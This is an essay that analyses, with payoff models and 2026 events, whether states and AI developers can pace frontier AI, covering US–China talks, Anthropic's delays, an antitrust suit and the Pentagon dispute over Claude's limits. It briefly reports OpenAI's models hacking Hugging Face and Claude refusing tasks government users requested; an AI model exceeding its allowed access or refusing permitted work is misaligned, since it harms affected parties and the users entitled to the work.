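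In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first day. But countries gain so little from the pause that they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to month 5.3.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome?

Whether the countries need the threat depends on how dangerous it is for one side to advance alone. In the 53 percent calculation, a mutual race becomes more dangerous while the risk from a lone advance stays at 20 percent. This might be realistic if most of the danger came from competition, for instance because rivals in a hurry skip safety tests. If most of it came from the technology itself, a lone advance would become more dangerous too. Once that risk rose above 34 percent, advancing alone would be worth less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause. Neither country would then want to cheat,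 so neither would need the threat.

This is why Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives when the danger is high. In their model, the risk depends only on the more capable company, so one company racing alone is as dangerous as two.

If sole control were worth 6 instead of 4, restarting would remain worthwhile until the risk of a mutual race reached 65 percent. A country that cares more about losing its position can therefore make a more believable threat, but it is also more tempted to cheat.

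Gan assumes that a timely restart recovers a half share of control, and that a country can only restart fully or keep waiting. A threat to resume at reduced speed, or for a few months, might be believable when a full restart is too dangerous. But the cheater would lose less from a limited restart, so deterring cheating would require a higher chance of discovery.

Cheating might also achieve less than the payoffs suggest. In one run of the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because the follower could use it to gain a military advantage.

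The figures in both models are illustrations, not estimates. Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. Nobody has measured the cost of monitoring a pause either, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The models are more useful for showing which conditions an agreement would have to meet.

### Would states pause without a threat?

Some researchers argue that countries could have reason to hold back even without a threat to resume racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically important work. In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the technology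 and harming both states.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a more capable state would usually win. According to the model's formulas, racing is the only stable outcome if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the result depends on whether the states trust each other. Above 8.9 times, each state would pause even if its rival raced. If winning gives a smaller advantage over the loser, both thresholds fall, which makes a pause easier to sustain.

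In the model, when one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states raced or both paused, and losing control does harm equal to twice the value of the prize. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21.

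A believable threat by the leader to resume racing would stop the laggard from racing, because the laggard's payoff from a mutual race is −0.20. But once the laggard is racing, the leader gets 0.51 by staying paused and only 0.45 by racing too, so the laggard can see that the leader would not carry out the threat.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real contest would involve more than two states, more than one decision and more choices than racing or pausing. Governments may also disagree about how bad a loss of control would be. Because a state can win while pausing, the pause resembles careful development more than a complete halt, and a real moratorium would demand a bigger sacrifice.

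The preprint cites open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so concern about AI can also lose influence over policy. Two of the seven co-authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Their affiliation is a reason to check the choice of evidence, though not to reject the mathematics.

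Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of mental work. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone is worth 4, a mutual race is worth 2 and being left behind is worth 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because haste increases several kinds of catastrophic risk and leaves less time for safety research. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because rivals might steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and a small lead might not bring lasting dominance. The payoffs become:

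| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

A country does at least as well by racing as by holding back, whatever its rival does, and any chance that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. The payoffs alone therefore do not support restraint, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

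The argument also depends on racing making a rival more likely to race. Suppose a country thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will race if it holds back, and a 60 percent chance if it races. Holding back is worth 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. Racing is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.8, so the country holds back. If the rival had a 60 percent chance of racing either way, holding back would be worth only 1.2, so the country would race. The threat to resume racing is one way to create this link, because each country learns from it that the other's restraint depends on its own.

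Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic and note that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, racing in response would make no sense, so the threat to do it would fail. With the payoffs in the table, that failure would do no harm, because a country would gain nothing by racing alone. But if racing alone were still worth 4, a country could race and expect its rival to hold back, as in Gan's model above 53 percent.

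### Is there a US–China commitment to withdraw from?

A government can threaten to resume racing only if it has agreed to hold back. The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but by late November 2026 they had not announced any limit on how fast either would develop it.

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. China's foreign ministry also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than a way for the two governments to notify each other of serious accidents or attacks. Even that would require agreement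 on which incidents to report.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Exchanging methods would not oblige either government to share its results, delay a model or admit inspectors to its data centres.

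Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said the next day that he and Xi would create some common safety mechanisms, but *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reported no details.

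The military understanding is the closest thing to a restraint that either side could threaten to end. China could say, for example, that it will let AI control major operations if the United States does. But outsiders would find it hard to prove whether a person had taken part in a decision, so neither government could be confident of detecting a breach. Retaliating in kind might also be dangerous for the country that made the threat, because it would have to trust its own systems to act without human control.

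Either government could threaten to leave the dialogue or close the incident channel. Carrying out either threat would deprive the other government of warnings and information, but the government that made it would lose them too. Neither loss seems large enough to make a government slow its AI development.

For now, the two countries have more cooperation to withdraw in trade than in AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they have extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027 and still disagree about American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Either could try to win a concession on AI by threatening to let the truce lapse. That would be an ordinary economic threat, and the country making it could carry it out without resuming a race that it considers dangerous.

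## Does an AI developer that holds back, or offers to, change what its rivals do?

A threat to leave usually puts pressure on its target because the target would be worse off if it were carried out. But if an AI developer threatens to stop building models unless its rivals slow down, those rivals may welcome its departure, because they could take over its customers, hire its engineers and rent the computing power it no longer needs.

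Suppose a rival would lose 5 without the developer's safety research but gain 20 by taking the developer's customers. Its net loss, *h* in the rule (*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c* + *r*, is then −15. The more firmly the rival believes the threat, the less it wants to comply, and it would refuse even if it lost nothing by complying. The threat to resume racing, which the formal models of pacing rely on, avoids this problem because a race can harm the rival too.

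A developer that wants to influence its rivals by holding back therefore needs another way to do it. It can withhold something else they value, offer to slow down if they do too, or slow down first and hope that staff, customers or governments push the others to follow.

### What a developer can withhold

| What it could withhold | Value to a rival | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Low to moderate | Rivals have their own researchers and can already read published work |
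| Data about incidents | Moderate, but high just after a new kind of failure | Similar systems tend to fail in similar ways |
| Agreement on joint standards | High for a cautious rival, low for one that wants to move fast | Standards stop less careful competitors from gaining an advantage |
| Staff | High | Few people can do the work, though they decide for themselves where to go |
| Public endorsement | Usually low | It matters most to a rival that is trying to win over regulators or recruits |

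These are rough judgements, but remarks by the developers support some of them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, complained in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already argued that developers need shared standards and a better understanding of each other's practices. So at least one large developer values information about its rivals' safety practices.

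Anthropic, the maker of Claude, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If he is right, the details would probably be useful to rivals.

A threat to withhold safety research or incident data would be hard to believe. Carrying it out would make the rival's systems more dangerous to everyone, including the developer making the threat, and a developer that says it cares about safety would find that hard to defend.

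A developer can compete for people who work elsewhere, though it can't withhold them. Amodei says he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this account in his newsletter, thezvi, likes the method but worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits want.

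### Three ways to hold back

A small game shows why a developer might refuse to stop alone but offer to stop together with a rival. Suppose each company gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both keep building. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. The table gives the developer's payoff first:

| The developer's policy | Rival keeps building | Rival pauses | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
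| Stop alone | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | Keep building |
| Promise to stop if the rival does | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | Pause, if it trusts the promise |
| Keep building and ask for a law | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | Keep building until a law binds both |

If the developer stops alone, the rival gains 1 by continuing. The rival would pause only if by continuing it also lost more than 1 in staff, customers or political support, so leading by example works only if it creates a loss that large.

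A conditional promise gives the rival a reason to pause, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. But the rival gets 0 if it pauses and the developer breaks its promise, so it should pause only if it thinks the developer is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word. The offer is also less likely to succeed when it depends on several companies. If four rivals must all agree, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of agreeing, there is only a 24 percent chance that all four will.

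A developer can sincerely want a law requiring both it and its rival to pause, and still keep building. If the law has a 20 percent chance of passing, asking for it while continuing to build is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.2, to the developer, compared with 0 if it stopped and its rival continued.

The three policies differ in how much monitoring they need. A developer that stops alone doesn't have to monitor anyone, but outsiders must be able to see that it has stopped before they can reward it or press others to follow. A conditional pause requires much more, because each company must be able to monitor the other for as long as the pause lasts. Under a law, a regulator does the monitoring, and it needs access to the companies and the power to punish violations.

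A developer that stops alone can show that it takes the danger seriously, because it loses money immediately, though stopping is weaker evidence if it needed the time to fix its own problems. A promise to stop if a rival does is little evidence by itself, since a developer can make it while expecting the rival to refuse. Asking for a law is also weak evidence, unless the law would hurt the developer more than its rivals.

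A law may also arrive too late. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse while an army cuts down his forest.

### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to release a model it found too dangerous until it had adequate safeguards. Other leading developers then published their own policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. This is one of the better examples of rivals following a developer's lead, although the policies were voluntary and each company could change its own.

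Anthropic did change its policy. It had originally committed to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had described in general terms which capabilities would require the fourth level, but had not published the detailed warning signs it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

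In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic withdrew a promise to set an example but asked its rivals for nothing, so the change was neither a threat nor an offer. It fits the payoff table, since a company with a large lead loses less by stopping alone. But it also meant that rivals could remove one restraint on Anthropic by catching up.

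By June, Anthropic had offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches. The post argues that Anthropic would never have to keep this promise, because at least one rival would always refuse.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter asking for the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

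OpenAI slowed down on its own the following month. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it improved its security and monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, so OpenAI had its own reasons to slow down.

### The first pacing essay

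In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers take three steps: let independent evaluators work inside their companies, agree with each other on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and support agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments.

Anthropic made a firm commitment only in the first step. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei promised to give evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, including offices, badges and company laptops. His promise did not depend on what other companies did, so he was setting an example. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

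The second step was an offer to negotiate, but Amodei did not say how much Anthropic would slow down if the others agreed. He argued that American companies could slow down at most by their lead over Chinese developers, who would otherwise overtake them. He did not say that Anthropic would withdraw anything if its rivals refused, so the essay contained no exit threat.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how other industry leaders responded within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that Amodei was right, and Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. These replies showed support for pacing, but a developer gives up much less by voicing support than by delaying a model.

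David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit, or an election trick. His dare came closer to a threat than anything Amodei had written, but Sacks was threatening the companies' reputations and wasn't offering any cooperation he could withdraw.

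Some of the cooperation had begun before the essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The essay probably influenced OpenAI's promise about evaluators, because Altman was responding directly to Amodei, but it can't explain OpenAI's August pause or the start of the joint work.

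### When an offer can become evidence of a cartel

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They want damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct. Their lawyers also want the case to cover other paying subscribers across the country, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

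The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other companies' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the plaintiffs date the coordination to the July letter. They object to competitors deciding among themselves whether to slow AI development, but do not dispute that safety may require a slowdown.

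Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI didn't believe it had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work on safety. Stan explains that the plaintiffs argue the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows they did so intentionally.

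Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law at issue, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't stop a company from deciding on its own to slow down. The conditional promise that works best in the payoff table carries the greatest legal risk because it asks a competitor for something in return. Developers may respond by acting alone or describing their offers vaguely, but vague offers give rivals less idea of what would satisfy the developer.

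The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies broke the law, and supporting the same general idea is not necessarily an agreement. By 3 October, the court had not allowed the case to proceed as a class action (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

The Trump administration gave the companies little reason to expect a waiver. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Chinese state media suspected that the Americans wanted to hold back competition from China, partly because Amodei had written about slowing Chinese progress and widening the American lead. An offer of restraint can therefore look like a bid for advantage, much as Jervis's spiral model predicts.

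### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei published a second part of the essay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said Anthropic needed the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

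Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It would also wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from all frontier developers, along with independent testing and other rules.

Anthropic set an example and asked for a law. It did not make its delay depend on anyone else's, or say that it would resume early if rivals refused to follow. Amodei said in a post on X, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that he was describing Anthropic's steps "in the hope that they'll be useful to others".

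Amodei called a six-week pause substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The delay was also partly known already. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in its stock market filing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the stated purpose was to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, and that the company warned investors such pauses could leave it behind its competitors. Better security protects the public if a dangerous model might be stolen, but it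 also protects Anthropic's business, so Anthropic might have wanted some of the delay even if it had no interest in influencing anyone.

### What Google and OpenAI were already doing

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, 12 days before Amodei's second essay, so the release can't have been a response to that essay. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google claimed first place for the model in one ranking of coding agents and third in a broader ranking of intelligence.

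There is no good reason to blame Anthropic's restraint for Google's release of Neon. Google could have known about Anthropic's delay from the October filing, but it released Neon only 23 days later, which is very little time to prepare a new model. Neon was also the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, so the series had begun before the filing.

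The release shows that Hassabis's endorsement was compatible with frequent releases. It doesn't show that Google ignored the September discussion, because Google might originally have planned an even faster schedule. The best evidence of influence would be an internal schedule from before September that Google later changed because of Anthropic. Outsiders have no such schedule, so they can only compare dates.

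OpenAI published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and said developers should prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman had made a similar argument about human control earlier that month. So Amodei's essay may have affected when OpenAI published, but it is unlikely to be the source of the statement's main ideas.

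In another example, OpenAI decided to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. The figures give rivals some of the information they would need to check a limit, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently.

OpenAI's call for common standards was an invitation to cooperate. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that such standards would stop more cautious companies from being at a disadvantage. OpenAI said its September pause in training had come at a "real competitive cost". But it didn't explain how anyone would enforce the standards, whereas Amodei wanted regulators with the power to block dangerous models.

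### Does leading by example work?

Amodei argues that a responsible practice can spread without a formal agreement, through what he calls a "race to the top". One developer shows that the practice is possible, and recruits, customers and journalists then ask other developers why they don't have it. This would explain why others published safety policies after Anthropic did in 2023, and why OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators.

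Both practices require far less sacrifice than a long delay. Suppose pressure from staff and customers would lead a rival to accept a sacrifice of up to 3 units. It would adopt a practice that requires 2, but refuse a slowdown that requires 20. The fact that rivals followed Anthropic on these practices is therefore weak evidence that they would copy a pause.

Even a practice that is easy to adopt can lose much of its value when another company adopts it. Mowshowitz welcomes the promises about evaluators but says the developers have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that independent audits would stop a company determined to game its risk reports. Counting the companies that adopt a policy would not show how much of its value had been lost.

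Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that while Anthropic tries to stay at the frontier so that others will copy its safety practices, its progress also pushes them to build more capable systems faster. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best safety practices Anthropic has in mind badly inadequate. He adds that a developer can set an example from second place, and says Amodei admits this. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

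Tech Trenches questions whether Anthropic gave up much in the latest example. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is good enough for it to continue. It released new models on 22 September and 9 November, before its shares began trading on 19 November. It did hold back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

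These objections don't show that the delay was fake. According to the post, some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk. Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If that is right, the company gave up more in that case than in the later one, although an outsider would struggle to measure the loss.

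Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay became news, but the company was also joining important stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost the company little.

Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that favour large companies that can afford to comply. In October, a leaked draft of a bill it had promoted in Congress strengthened this suspicion, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise the text. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI is public. A proposal can benefit both Anthropic and the public, so a commercial motive alone is not a reason to reject it.

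### Would developers pause if everyone else did?

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say, as the blogger Scott Alexander requested, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant companies and countries. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If those states paused too, that objection would no longer apply, but his other reasons still would. He believes that AI could bring enormous benefits and that developers can build it safely, and he promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer do so safely.

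Anthropic's conditional offer in June is a partial answer because it concerned slowing down together, but agreeing to develop AI more slowly doesn't mean accepting an indefinite pause. OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and thinks every frontier developer should be willing to commit to this. That position leaves open whether OpenAI would join a general pause if it believed it could build superintelligence safely.

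Rivals would learn more from a developer's explicit refusal to join a perfectly verified pause than from its agreement, because a developer that prefers to keep building could still agree if it expected someone else to refuse. Agreement would be harder to fake if the developer named the companies and countries that had to join, the length of the pause and the inspections it would accept. Rivals could then test the offer by agreeing to those terms.

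## What happened when governments, AI companies and staff threatened to walk away over safety terms?

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of Claude. It threatened to stop doing business with the company and to punish it. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out most of its threats. The lawsuits that followed made private emails public, so outsiders can compare what each side offered before and after the ultimatum.

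### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

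In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that a promise to obey the law was not enough because American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable, but the Department of War had not accepted.

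The department objected to a private company having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

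Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Anthropic said it was not walking away from negotiations (O'Brien, 2026), and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. So Anthropic did not itself threaten to walk away, although President Trump and Hegseth both accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He called the decision final. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

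### Ending a contract and punishing a supplier

Only part of this was a threat to withdraw cooperation. The department could stop buying Claude, but telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic was closer to an attack. Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude would have forced the two to keep working together.

| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
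| End of the department's own purchases | Lost business | Neither court objected |
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lost business with agencies that had no part in the dispute | A California court ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Lost private customers, even for non-military work | The California court found he had no authority for it |
| Designation under a 2010 procurement law | Exclusion from national security systems | The California court ruled it unlawful |
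| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Contractors could not use Claude in work for the department | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |
| Defense Production Act | Compulsory supply without the limits | Not used |

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly and had denied it a fair hearing. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

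The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the supply-chain risk designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law at issue in the California case required a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the 2018 law more broadly covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive.

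The two courts also emphasised different facts. Lin found that the two military limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down Claude once the department was running it. The appeals court focused on training. It noted that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, and said the department could reasonably fear that a future defence system would fail in the same way. Lin's order describes one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

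Lin and the D.C. Circuit's majority disagreed about the department's motive, which matters for anyone deciding how to respond to a similar threat. If Lin is right, the public argument brought the penalties, and Anthropic might have lost only the contract had it refused quietly. The majority thought the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, so a private refusal could have led to the same result. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that a contractor in this position must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

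On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use Claude under the ruling.

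### Why did Anthropic refuse?

The contract alone gave Anthropic little reason to comply. Even if the department had spent the full $200 million, Anthropic would have received about $100 million a year. That was less than 1 percent of its revenue, which it had announced two weeks before the refusal was running at an annual rate of $14 billion.

The penalties put far more money at risk. Anthropic told the California court that they could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had reason to stress its losses because it was asking the court for protection, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

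The rule (*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c* + *r* shows how much difference the penalties could have made. The probabilities below are invented, and $3 billion stands in for Anthropic's estimate:

| What Anthropic might have expected | *h* | *p* | *q* | Expected benefit of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the contract only | $0.2 billion | 0.9 | 0.1 | $0.16 billion |
| Loss of the contract, plus penalties | $3 billion | 0.6 | 0.1 | $1.5 billion |
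| The same, with a department that might punish it anyway | $3 billion | 0.6 | 0.4 | $0.6 billion |

In the last two rows, *p* is lower because a court might block the penalties, as Lin did within four weeks. The last row reflects the government lawyers' argument during the case that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties just by accepting the department's terms on 27 February.

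That conclusion probably overstates what Anthropic could have known at the time. The lawyers made their argument months later, and Hegseth had presented acceptance as the way to avoid the designation. But Anthropic had some reason to doubt that one concession would end the dispute. The department had worked under the same two limits for about two years without treating them as a security risk, then decided it could not accept them.

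Complying would also have done Anthropic serious harm, so *c* was high. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose. It would also have had to supply Claude for uses it considered unsafe.

Yielding in public would have added to this through *r*. Amodei had called for firm limits on both uses in a January essay and discussed them with the New York Times on 12 February. Anthropic recruits people partly on its reputation for safety, and in February it had already dropped its pledge to pause development. A second retreat, under a public deadline, might have led staff to leave and shown other governments that its limits were negotiable.

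Amodei said the two added threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. A government could consistently think a product essential and its maker unreliable, but each threat made the other less effective. Hegseth's threat to compel supply gave Anthropic reason to think the department would find it hard to stop using Claude. It also gave Anthropic less reason to consent, because under compulsion the company would not have had to agree to uses it opposed.

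There is little sign that the ultimatum hardened Anthropic's position. The company had dropped most of its restrictions beforehand, kept the same two afterwards, and was still exchanging draft contract language in early March. An earlier, politer request had also failed to change its position.

### How other suppliers and their staff responded

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. The department therefore had an outside option it was willing to use, as the outside option principle requires.

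Altman said OpenAI's agreement respected limits similar to Anthropic's on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked the following week. If Altman was right, the department objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's say over how to apply them, but if Amodei was right, OpenAI had accepted terms that Anthropic refused.

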